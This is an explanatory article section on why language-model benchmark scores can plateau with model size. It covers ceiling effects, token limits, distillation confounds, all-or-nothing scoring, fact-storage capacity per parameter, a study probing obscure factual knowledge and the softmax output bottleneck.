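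### Scores near the top, and tasks that are too short

A curve can be flat because the scores are already close to the test's maximum, which is called a ceiling effect. With written reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters score 97.0, 97.4, 96.8 and 97.2 percent on MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems. That leaves only about 3 points for improvement, and the standard error is 0.8 points. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, the same models score 65.6, 67.3, 70.4 and 72.9 percent. This gain of 7 points equals only about two of AIME's 30 problems. The Qwen team averaged 64 attempts per problem, but that doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few problems. The rise still suggests that the larger models are better at mathematics, and the flat MATH-500 scores can't rule this out because they are so close to the maximum.

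Small gains near the top of a short test can also mean large gains on longer work. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and one mistake spoils the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this to one half gives the length at which the model has an even chance:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99 the length is 69 steps, and at p = 0.995 it is 138. When p is close to 1, the length is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles it. A test of 500 single steps would be unlikely to detect this improvement, because the score would rise by only half a percentage point, which is slightly less than the standard error of the difference.

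Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and then measured performance on long tasks directly. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. The prompt supplied the plan and the facts, so the model only had to carry out the plan carefully. They tested Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models from 4 to 27 billion.

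All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a one-turn test would have shown a plateau. In both families, however, the larger models kept the total correct for more turns. Sinha and colleagues write that the improvements "do not seem diminishing", but they don't fit a scaling law because they have at most four sizes per family.

However, the measured lengths were short, and even Qwen3-32B fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. By the formula, that would mean an accuracy of at most 95.5 percent per turn, but its first turn was nearly perfect, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were better at handling a long, error-free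 history but were still vulnerable to their own mistakes, while Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were not. The formula explains why short tests can hide progress, but its assumption of constant accuracy fails in practice, so forecasting performance on long tasks requires scores from such tasks.

A later study found slower growth. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which have 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this family by training existing models on the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1. One task was to add up a list of n numbers between 0 and 100, with n ranging from 2 to 500 and 100 lists at each length. The researchers described the chance of a correct sum by

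P(n) = P∞ + (P₀ − P∞) · e^(−n/ν)

where P₀ is the accuracy for the shortest lists, P∞ the accuracy that remains for very long ones, and ν the length over which performance decays. If P₀ is 1 and P∞ is 0, this is the same curve as pᵗ, with a constant chance of error for each number in the list.

The decay length ν rose from 26 numbers at 1.5 billion parameters to 364 at 70 billion. It grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.69, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the parameter count therefore multiplies the solvable length by about 1.6, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 5. The best estimates of the exponent were also between 0 and 1 for the other three tasks: checking brackets, finding an element in a list, and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones.

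Laber and colleagues call this diminishing returns because each added parameter adds less length than the one before. This conflicts less with Sinha and colleagues than it seems to. A curve that multiplies by 5 with every tenfold increase in size bends upwards on a logarithmic size axis, so nothing here resembles a plateau.

The same law can look flat or steep depending on the length of the test. The fit is close to ν = 20 × N^0.69, with N in billions of parameters. If accuracy starts at 100 percent and decays to zero, the fit gives the following scores. None of these scores were measured, and those for 1,000 numbers are extrapolated to twice the length of the longest list in the study.

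| Numbers to add | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 88 | 92 | 96 | 97 |
| 200 | 0 | 7 | 20 | 40 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

From 14 to 70 billion parameters, the score rises by 5 points with ten numbers and by 39 with 200. With 1,000 numbers, the first three models appear to plateau at zero. When a test's difficulty can be adjusted, it makes sense to run it at several levels and compare neighbouring sizes at a level where both score somewhere in the middle.

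The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests, because the four smaller models started from Qwen models and the largest from a Llama model. Laber and colleagues name this difference as a possible source of error. The four Qwen-based models are a fairer series. They all learned from about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review. But that series ends at 32 billion parameters, and the 70-billion model is Llama-based, so it can't show how a larger Qwen model would have performed.

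### Answers that run out of room

When models reason in writing, evaluators normally limit how many tokens they can use, and count an answer that reaches the limit as wrong. If larger models write longer answers to hard problems, the limit can flatten the curve or make it fall.

This seems to have happened in *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a collection of newly written mathematics problems. The paper counts a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts is correct. On the easier part, 702 problems from olympiad to early graduate level, the scores of the original dense Qwen3 models rise from 36 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 71 percent at 32 billion. Two mixture-of-experts models from an updated Qwen3 release do not continue this rise. The one with 30 billion total parameters scores 71.2 percent, and the one with 235 billion scores 67.7 percent.

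The limit for these runs was 16,384 tokens. When Son and colleagues raised it to 81,920, the 235-billion-parameter model reached 70.2 percent, and they concluded that output length had been holding it back. The easier problems are weak evidence for this, since the original gap and the recovery are both only a few points, and the standard error of such a difference is roughly 2.5. The 340 harder problems are better evidence, because the same change raised the model's score on them from 15.0 to 22.4 percent. The 30-billion-parameter model had scored 15.6 percent with the shorter limit but was not run with the longer one, so the true order of the two models is still unknown.

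The selection of problems may also have lowered the larger model's score. Most of the harder problems were added only after several large open models, including Qwen3-235B, had failed to solve them. The 30-billion-parameter model was not among the models named as filters. Keeping only the problems that one model gets wrong lowers its score relative to the rest of its family, which can look like a plateau at that model's size.

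Length limits can also exaggerate the gain from size. In the bracket task of Laber and colleagues, guessing would score 50 percent, but the smaller models fell towards zero on long strings because they often gave no answer within the 75,000-token limit. Part of the apparent gain from size was therefore a gain in finishing at all. Checking the share of unfinished answers at each size can reveal either distortion. If the share differs much between sizes, all the models need to be rerun with a higher limit. Dropping the unfinished answers from the score doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to belong to the hardest problems.

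### Sizes with different training

The table summarises how training differed among the dense models in four families.

| Family | Size (billions of parameters) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Distillation or pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 36 each | Distilled in post-training |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 36 | None |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 2, 8 | Distilled in pre-training |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 13 | None in pre-training |
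| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 2, 4, 12, 14 | Distilled in pre-training |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | Up to 9 | Pruned, then distilled in pre-training |

The Gemma 3 figures come from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) explains that the company made both text-only models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing parts of the trained network), then used the predictions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models to recover the lost performance. Because these two models are partly cut-down copies of a larger model, they provide little evidence of what a model with 1 or 3 billion parameters learns by itself. The token count comes from a model card hosted by NVIDIA.

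Distillation helps because it gives the small model more information per token. In ordinary pre-training, the target is the single token that came next, while in distillation it is the whole set of probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigned to the possible next tokens. The Gemma 2 team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens both ways. The average score over three tests was 60.3 percent with ordinary training and 67.7 percent with distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

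If a developer distils only the smaller models in a family, their scores rise while the largest model's score stays the same, so the curve flattens at the top. Gemma 2 was trained this way, with distillation for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models but not the 27-billion one. Its MMLU slope falls from 35 points per tenfold increase in parameters between the first two models to 8 between the last two. If distillation added 7 points to the 9-billion model, as it did in the small experiment, the slope between the last two would be about 16 points lower than if both had been trained the same way. This estimate is rough, since the benefit could well differ at 9 billion parameters and on MMLU.

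Distilling every size in a family, instead of only some, can lower the whole curve without flattening it. The Gemma 2 team trained models with 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters and measured their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Ordinary training gave 23, 19 and 17, and distillation from a single 7-billion-parameter teacher gave 21, 17 and 15. Gemma 3, which distilled every size, is therefore easier to interpret than Gemma 2 in this respect. The size of the shift is still hard to predict for any given model, because larger teachers don't always produce better students. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found this in pre-training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

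Qwen3 used distillation after pre-training, and its report compares this with reinforcement learning at 8 billion parameters. Starting from the same partly trained model, reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2025 score from 42.8 to 55.5 percent, while further distillation raised it to 65.5 percent in about a tenth of the computing time. The released 8-billion model scores 67.3 percent and the 32-billion model 72.9, a slope of about 9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If the smaller model had scored only the 55.5 percent reached with reinforcement learning, the slope would have been about 29. That figure is only an illustration, because the comparison used only mathematics and coding problems in training. Still, it shows that a choice about post-training can make a steep curve look nearly flat.

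Qwen3's base models show how scores change with size before any distillation. From 14 to 32 billion parameters, they gain 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 5.5 on SuperGPQA. Some of the flattening in the post-trained models, including the small gain over the same step on BeyondBench, may therefore come from post-training. However, the plateau on MATH already appears in the base models, so distillation in post-training can't explain it. This check doesn't work for Gemma 2 or Llama 3.2, whose pre-training included distillation.

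Unequal token counts, by contrast, usually make a curve steeper. The largest Gemma 2 model saw 6.5 times as many tokens as the smallest. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, its extra parameters should lower its loss by 0.14 and its extra data by another 0.06. About 30 percent of the predicted improvement would then come from the extra data. In Gemma 2, distillation of the smaller models partly offsets this effect, and we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributes.

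Release dates can matter even more. Alibaba later updated the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under nearly the same name. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports a score of 81.3 percent on AIME 2025 with written reasoning for the updated version, compared with 67.3 percent for the original 8-billion-parameter model. Someone who mixed the two releases would see a 14-point drop when the parameter count doubled.

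Research families such as Pythia avoid most of these problems. Its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, without distillation. The data term in the loss formula is therefore the same for every model, and differences between sizes can be attributed to parameter count with much more confidence. But these models are weak by current standards. On hard multiple-choice tests they score at chance level, as Marín's results show, so even a family with well-controlled training can produce a false plateau if the test is too difficult. Pythia is more useful for studying loss and simple tasks.

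### All-or-nothing scoring

Marín relates the flat MMLU scores to an older dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues documented tasks on which smaller models scored near zero or chance and larger ones scored much higher, and called these abilities emergent. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps may come from how researchers score answers.

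Their point follows from the same arithmetic as the step-length formula. Suppose five models of increasing size get each token of an answer right with probability 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, a steady gain. If the answer has 20 tokens and earns credit only when all of them are correct, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 12 percent. The first three models look like a plateau and the last like a sudden breakthrough. Scoring each token separately, or using any other measure that gives credit for being closer to the right answer, would show gradual improvement.

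This explanation covers many plateaus at zero but probably not all jumps. The loss dropped abruptly on some of the tokens that Michaud and colleagues studied in Pythia, and because the loss gives partial credit, scoring can't have created those drops. Marín suggests that some abilities may never emerge in models of this kind at any size, but the MMLU scores are too close to what a fixed guess would score to support this.

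Another practical objection to replacing all-or-nothing scores is that someone who needs a correct sum or a working program gets no benefit from one that is 90 percent right. For that person, the sudden rise is real even if the underlying progress is steady. Sinha and colleagues measure task length on an all-or-nothing basis for the same reason. Partial credit can also mislead, because a model can get closer to the answer of a long multiplication by getting the first and last digits right without being able to do the steps in between.

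When a plateau is near zero, it helps to score the same answers both strictly and with partial credit. If partial credit rises with size while the strict score stays flat, the larger models are improving, but not yet enough to raise the strict score. If both scores are flat and the other checks turn up no other explanation, a real limit becomes more likely.

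## Limits on how many facts the parameters can store

If checks reveal no sign of a false plateau, storage is the best-measured limit to consider. A model that answers from memory when a university was founded must store that year in its parameters, which can hold only a finite amount of information. If each parameter takes up 16 bits of computer memory, the model can store at most 16 bits of information per parameter, and trained models store far less than that.

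### Counting knowledge in bits

Picking one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits. A birth city drawn at random from a list of 200 therefore carries 7.6 bits. How much of that a model has stored depends on the probability p that it gives to the right city:

stored bits = log₂ D − log₂ (1/p)

A model that assigns equal probability to each of 200 possible answers gives the correct one p = 1/200 and has stored no information about the fact. At p = 1/2 it has stored 6.6 bits, and at p = 1 it has stored the full 7.6 bits.

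Such calculations are difficult for real text, because nobody knows how many separate facts it contains or how well a model could guess one from another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These attributes have about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. Learning which names were used adds log₂ 160, or about 7 bits per person, when a million names are drawn from 160 million possible ones.

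A program wrote a short English biography of each person, choosing from 50 possible sentences for each attribute and putting the chosen sentences in random order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on these biographies. They then added up the loss on only the tokens that carried facts and converted the total into a number of stored bits.

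After enough training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters would hold about 3.8 million of these biographies. Depth and width made little difference to storage per parameter in models with at least two layers. Even models with only attention layers came close to 2 bits per parameter, so storage doesn't depend on one component.

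The models could also use most of what they had stored if they had seen each biography in varied wording. After Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions about half of the people, the models correctly answered most questions about the other half. Models that had seen each biography in only one wording could recite it but answered almost no questions about it. A model can therefore score low on a factual test because it can't retrieve facts it has stored.

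### What the 2-bit figure needs

The 2-bit result required 1,000 exposures, meaning that each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. This needn't take 1,000 passes over the data, since a famous fact may appear far more than 1,000 times in a single pass through a large collection of web pages. The table shows how the figure changes under other conditions. Some of the values are approximate because they are derived from ratios that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

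| Training condition | Stored bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 8 bits each | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 4 bits each | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts, counting total parameters | 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, with seven eighths of the text about other people | 0.05 |
| The same mixture, with a marker before each useful text | 0.5 |

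The mixture-of-experts model used only about 9 percent of its parameters on each token but could store facts in nearly all of them. In the last two rows, the other text described 100 million other people, each mentioned less than once on average. The models could learn almost nothing about these people, yet the extra text cut the storage of useful facts by a factor of 20. More exposures restored most of the lost storage. Extra text that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did not reduce storage.

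These conditions matter more for real models than the 2-bit figure. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They base this on a count of about 20 billion words and their untested belief that those words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If they are right, models with 8 billion parameters miss obscure facts from Wikipedia because those facts appear too rarely in training, among too much other text, for the models to reach the 2-bit rate, and not because the models would lack capacity at that rate.

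### Why other experiments give other figures

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their training data consisted of sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained no facts or grammar. Each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these sequences and measured how many bits each model saved in encoding its own training data. The saving rose with the amount of data until it levelled off when the model was full.

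Much of the difference from 2 bits probably comes from the task. Every token in a random sequence counts towards the total, and the model only has to continue a sequence from its beginning. A model trained on biographies must also learn English sentences, which don't count towards the total, and must connect a name to an employer regardless of the wording.

The amount of repetition also differs. Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. Their model with 6.9 million parameters would have seen each sequence about 57,000 times if the dataset were just large enough to fill it. One of their models stored little more than half of its maximum when the dataset was so large that it saw each sequence only about 256 times. Numerical precision had little effect, since doubling it from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised average capacity only from 3.5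 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a third figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. The model must recognise each example to recall its label, which probably uses parameters without adding to the measured bits. In all three experiments, capacity grows in proportion to size, but the number of bits per parameter depends on what the model stores and how often it sees it. Two bits is therefore a reasonable estimate for facts seen many times in training, but not for everything a model stores.

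Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity in facts instead of bits. Using a real table of 10 million companies, with details such as each company's legal representative and founding date, they measured the largest set of facts that a model could reproduce with at least 95 percent accuracy. The number of facts in this set rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting the token table, also predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million.

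Capacity also rose with the number of passes over the data, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, the models could memorise almost nothing to that standard. Pre-training usually makes about one pass, so a model is unlikely to memorise a fact that appears in only a few documents.

The models stored related facts inefficiently. Storing who represents a company and which company that person represents took as much space as storing two unrelated facts. The models also saved no space when they stored two companies' longitudes and the difference between them, although the difference can be calculated from the longitudes. They saved space only when two attributes of the same company were correlated, such as its type and the code for that type.

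### Eight billion parameters and the founding years

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds at most about 16 billion bits. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) estimates that a founding year contains about 9 bits, because the years from 1500 to 2025 give roughly 500 options and log₂ 500 is about 9. The model could therefore store at most about 1.8 billion founding years.

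That number is far too high. The 9 bits cover only the year, but the model must also recognise the name of the university or bridge. Many parameters serve grammar, reasoning and other skills, and frequent material takes up space that rare facts could use. Most facts also appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training text, and capacity is halved even at 100 exposures. In the other direction, a founding year takes somewhat less than 9 bits to store, because a model can guess that a university is more likely to date from 1960 than from 1560.

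Lu and colleagues provide a more realistic rate. They experimented on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and estimated that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data to store all of its roughly 15 billion entries. That is 15 facts per 1,000 parameters, or 120 million facts for a model with 8 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of the first figure. Even 120 million may be too high, because the estimate extrapolates a linear trend to a model about 2,000 times the size of their largest, and real pre-training doesn't repeat every fact 100 times.

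### Why scores rise by a constant amount per tenfold

If ten times the parameters hold ten times the facts, it may seem odd that factual scores don't rise tenfold. The reason lies in how tests sample facts. Suppose we rank all facts from the most to the least often stated in the training text, and a model with N parameters knows the first cN of them, where c is the number of facts per parameter. A test has questions from rank r₁ to rank r₂, spread evenly over the logarithm of rank, with as many questions between ranks 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. While cN lies between r₁ and r₂, the share of questions that the model can answer is

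share known = (log₁₀ cN − log₁₀ r₁) / (log₁₀ r₂ − log₁₀ r₁)

Multiplying N by ten adds 1 to the numerator, whatever the starting size. If the ranks span six factors of ten, each tenfold increase in parameters adds one sixth to the fraction, or about 17 percentage points. The constant c shifts the line left or right but doesn't change its slope, so we can't work out from the slope how many bits each parameter holds. We also can't conclude from a straight line that storage is proportional to size, because the line would still be straight, with half the slope, if the number of known facts grew only as the square root of N.

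The straight line depends on the assumption that questions are spread evenly over log rank. A test that sampled all facts equally would consist almost entirely of very rare ones, and its score would rise in proportion to size, say from 1 to 10 percent with a tenfold increase. That curve bends upwards on a logarithmic size axis. An even spread arises if a test picks facts in proportion to how often people mention them and if mentions follow Zipf's law, under which the fact at rank r appears about 1/r as often as the top one. Li instead explains the straight line by saying that the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically. Under Zipf's law, however, that number is inversely proportional to the cutoff, so the explanation fails without an assumption about the questions.

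A test confined to one band of rarity can show a plateau even while storage grows steadily. If the test covers facts ranked between 10 million and 100 million, and models store 15 facts per 1,000 parameters, a model needs 0.7 billion parameters to know the first of these facts and 6.7 billion to know them all. A family with the sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, would score 0, 41, 78, 100, 100 and 100 percent. The scores would look flat to someone who tested only sizes below 0.7 billion or only sizes above 7 billion. Real curves bend more gently, because models trained on different text learn facts in different orders.

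### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li tested this pattern on many real models with 1,400 short questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Li aimed to choose facts that a model must have stored because it can't work them out. Of these questions, 557 come from Wikidata and mostly ask for founding years or similar attributes, and 401 come from a language model. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li wrote or collected the other 97 by hand.

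Six "landmark" models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that none can answer. The gains below come from straight-line fits to each tier's scores on 93 open models. The last column shows how one model's scores fall as rarity increases.

| Tier | Landmark (billions of total parameters) | Example | Points per tenfold | Gemma 3 27B (percent) |
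|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 (0.5) | Capital of Norway | 7 | 98 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 (7.6) | Composer of the Enigma Variations | 14 | 98 |
| 3 | Qwen3 (32) | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 28 | 64 |
| 4 | Qwen3 (235) | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 30 | 36 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1,000) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22 | 15 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) | Founding year of Museu da Misericórdia | 8 | 6 |
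| 7 | None | Where the river Bolshaya Khopa ends | 2 | 8 |

The easy tiers gain little because most models already know the answers, and the hardest because almost none do. Averaging the seven tiers gives a nearly straight line. After Li removed 89 ambiguous questions, the fit for the 93 models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, was

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

with the score in percent and N in billions of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters should score about 39 percent and one with 80 billion about 55. R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, is 0.91.

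Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such models store facts in all their experts. It could also explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B does better relative to the dense Qwen3 models on SuperGPQA, which requires much specialist knowledge, than on MATH. But the R² values exaggerate the difference. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the active sizes lie close together, which in itself lowers R². In the first version of Li's data, the typical error in predicting size was only 13 percent larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

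Li also tested whether newer models know more facts than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual scores at fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically significant. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.04 to 0.33, so a gain of up to 4 points a year remains possible, equal to the effect of making a model 1.8 times larger. The Densing Law, a proposed trend of rapidly rising capability per parameter, would predict 1.29 points a month. Scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at fixed size, so better training has done much less for rare facts than for science problems.

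Letting models reason in writing raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of runs with and without it, and there was no gain in tier 7. This is consistent with a storage limit, since reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never stored. However, one large model gained 17 points, so some scores without written reasoning understate what a model has stored.

### How far to trust the line

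Part of the pattern comes from how Li selected the questions. The landmarks from 0.5 to 1,000 billion parameters span 3.3 factors of ten, and ideal models that matched each landmark would gain four of the seven tiers over that range. That is 57 points, or 17 per tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 that Li measured. The slope and much of the straightness therefore reflect where Li placed the landmarks. Li also dropped the roughly 15 percent of candidate questions that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one did not, which removes many of the cases where knowledge fails to grow with size. But most of the 93 models were not used to choose the questions, and models from 19 developers still fall near one line. This is good evidence that size governs how many rare facts a model knows, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

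Individual models' scores vary widely around the line. When Li estimated a model's size from its score, the 90 percent prediction band extended a factor of 3.2 in either direction. That is equivalent to about 8 points on the test, whereas doubling the parameters adds only 5. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B scores as high as the line predicts for a model with about 490 billion parameters, while several small Qwen models score as low as it predicts for models less than half their size. Because models of the same size can score so differently, training must matter too, and most models can't be at a hard limit.

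Refusals add to the scatter because the scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 51 percent, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores 73 percent. On tier 5, the newer model declined 85 percent of the questions and the older one only 15 percent, so the newer model probably hasn't lost as many facts as its score suggests. If a developer trains the larger members of a family to be more cautious, their factual scores can flatten even as they store more facts.

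The study's history is also a reason for some caution. Li produced the first version with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC then flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Correcting both problems cut the size estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Li agreed that the method couldn't reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revised version, whose results appear above, doesn't penalize errors. Sturb and LawrenceC found the same lack of improvement over time in every variation they tried, which makes it one of the more dependable results.

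### Which plateaus storage can explain

A storage limit can explain why a model family scores near zero on facts of a certain rarity, improves over a range of sizes and then levels off near the maximum score. It can also explain why scores on a broad factual test rise by only 15 or so points per tenfold increase in parameters. Gemma 3's average knowledge score slows from a gain of 23 points per tenfold increase to 9, which a storage limit could explain if the questions mostly concern common facts. Sorting the questions by how often people look up their subjects would help test this. If storage is responsible, each larger model should answer more of the questions about rare subjects, even where the average barely moves.

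Limited fact storage is a poor explanation for plateaus on tasks that need few facts. Examples include Qwen3's flat MATH scores and InternVL's flat map scores, since the competition problem or video supplies most of the information the model needs. A limit on the number of reasoning steps may explain these plateaus instead. Looping, which passes each token through the same layers several times, can ease that limit but doesn't increase the number of facts a model can store.

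Retrieval can directly test whether models fail because they can't recall a fact. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt, so the model can read the fact instead. In the test, models of every size get the passage that contains the answer. If all the scores rise close to the maximum, the models lacked the fact or couldn't recall it. If the smaller models still fail, they have trouble understanding or using the passage, which more storage wouldn't solve.

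Lu and colleagues recommend retrieval because storing all public facts in parameters would take so many resources, but they didn't test it. For rare facts, retrieval is usually a better first step than a larger model, since by Li's line even a tenfold increase in size adds only about 16 points. Retrieval works best when the question names what to look up. If a doctor asks about a set of symptoms, the answer may depend on a rare disease that the question doesn't mention, and a model that hasn't stored the connection may not search for that disease.

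## Limits from narrow layers and from competition between skills

A model may have room for every fact it needs and still perform poorly because the vectors passed between its layers have too few dimensions. It may also use those dimensions for common skills and never learn rare ones. Either limit could reduce performance even on tasks that need few facts.

### The output layer

After the last layer, a model holds a vector h of d numbers, where d is the width. The output layer stores another vector of d numbers, w, for every token in the vocabulary. It gives each token the score

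score = w · h

which is the sum of the products of matching entries. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total.

A model's vocabulary is much larger than its width, d. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, while its 160-million-parameter model has a width of 768. If we put the model's scores in a table with one row per context and one column per token, every row is a weighted sum of the same d patterns, so the table has a rank of at most d. Converting the scores to log-probabilities subtracts a constant from each row, so the table of log-probabilities has a rank of at most d + 1. Real text may need more patterns than that, in which case the model can't match the true probabilities in every context, however good its other layers are. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

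Suppose a model has width 2 and its token vectors lie around a circle. If h points at one token, that token gets the highest score, and lengthening h pushes its probability as close to 1 as we like. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, whatever the vocabulary size. But the model cannot represent an even choice between only two tokens on opposite sides of the circle. Any nonzero h that scores the two equally gives a higher score to every token between them on one side, and h = 0 scores all tokens equally. The bottleneck should therefore do the most harm in contexts with several plausible continuations.

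Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, looked for signs of this limit in Pythia, whose developers released many snapshots of each model during training. In models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the loss fell at first but rose again late in training. Between its best snapshot and its last, the 160-million-parameter model's score fell from 79.6 to 73.4 percent on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 40.3 to 38.0 percent on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage. The small models' final losses were on average 8 percent higher than a scaling law fitted to the larger models predicted. Comparing only the final Pythia models may therefore overestimate how much increasing the parameter count from 160 million to 1 billion would help with better training.

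Two findings point to the output layer. In the models with up to 160 million parameters, the final vectors abruptly became similar in direction around when the loss rose. Godey and colleagues also froze several trained models, including a 7-billion-parameter Llama, and trained new output layers of limited rank on their final vectors. Performance worsened noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

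The same researchers estimated how many patterns real text needs by counting which tokens follow each sequence of four tokens. With 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, the approximation error fell by half, but it became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. Few models are that wide, and many narrower ones work well, so most of the missing patterns must have little effect on performance.

A narrow output layer doesn't always seem to cause a decline. OPT's 125-million-parameter model is as narrow as Pythia's 160-million-parameter one, but its final vectors don't bunch together strongly, and it may have avoided the decline. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model got worse without this bunching. Only Pythia had enough published snapshots of models of suitable sizes, so the late decline could partly reflect how its developers trained it.

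### A dispute about the cause

Godey and Artzi argue that the main harm happens during training. Training computes a gradient, which describes how each number in the model should change to lower the loss. At the output layer, the gradient has one entry per token in the vocabulary. The output layer compresses these entries to d numbers as the gradient passes back to the earlier layers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, this compression removes 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's magnitude.

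To measure the effect of the output layer's rank, researchers trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters and identical layers of width 4,096, but with output layers of ranks from 32 to 4,096. Each increase in rank lowered the loss. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. Even going from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average test score by 0.55 points. This suggests that a narrow output layer has a small, gradual effect on performance that continues well past a width of 1,000.

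A lower rank also changes the scores a model can produce, so the experiment can't show that the gradient was responsible. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects in a model with 2.26 million parameters and a width of 96. Halving the rank of only the gradient sent back to the earlier layers raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.18 when the rank of the output layer itself was halved. About a third of the increase therefore came through the gradient, although the proportion could differ in a model a thousand times larger. Murugan also points out that the part of the gradient that doesn't reach the earlier layers still trains the output layer. Removing that part from the output layer's updates raised the loss of a smaller model by 0.63.

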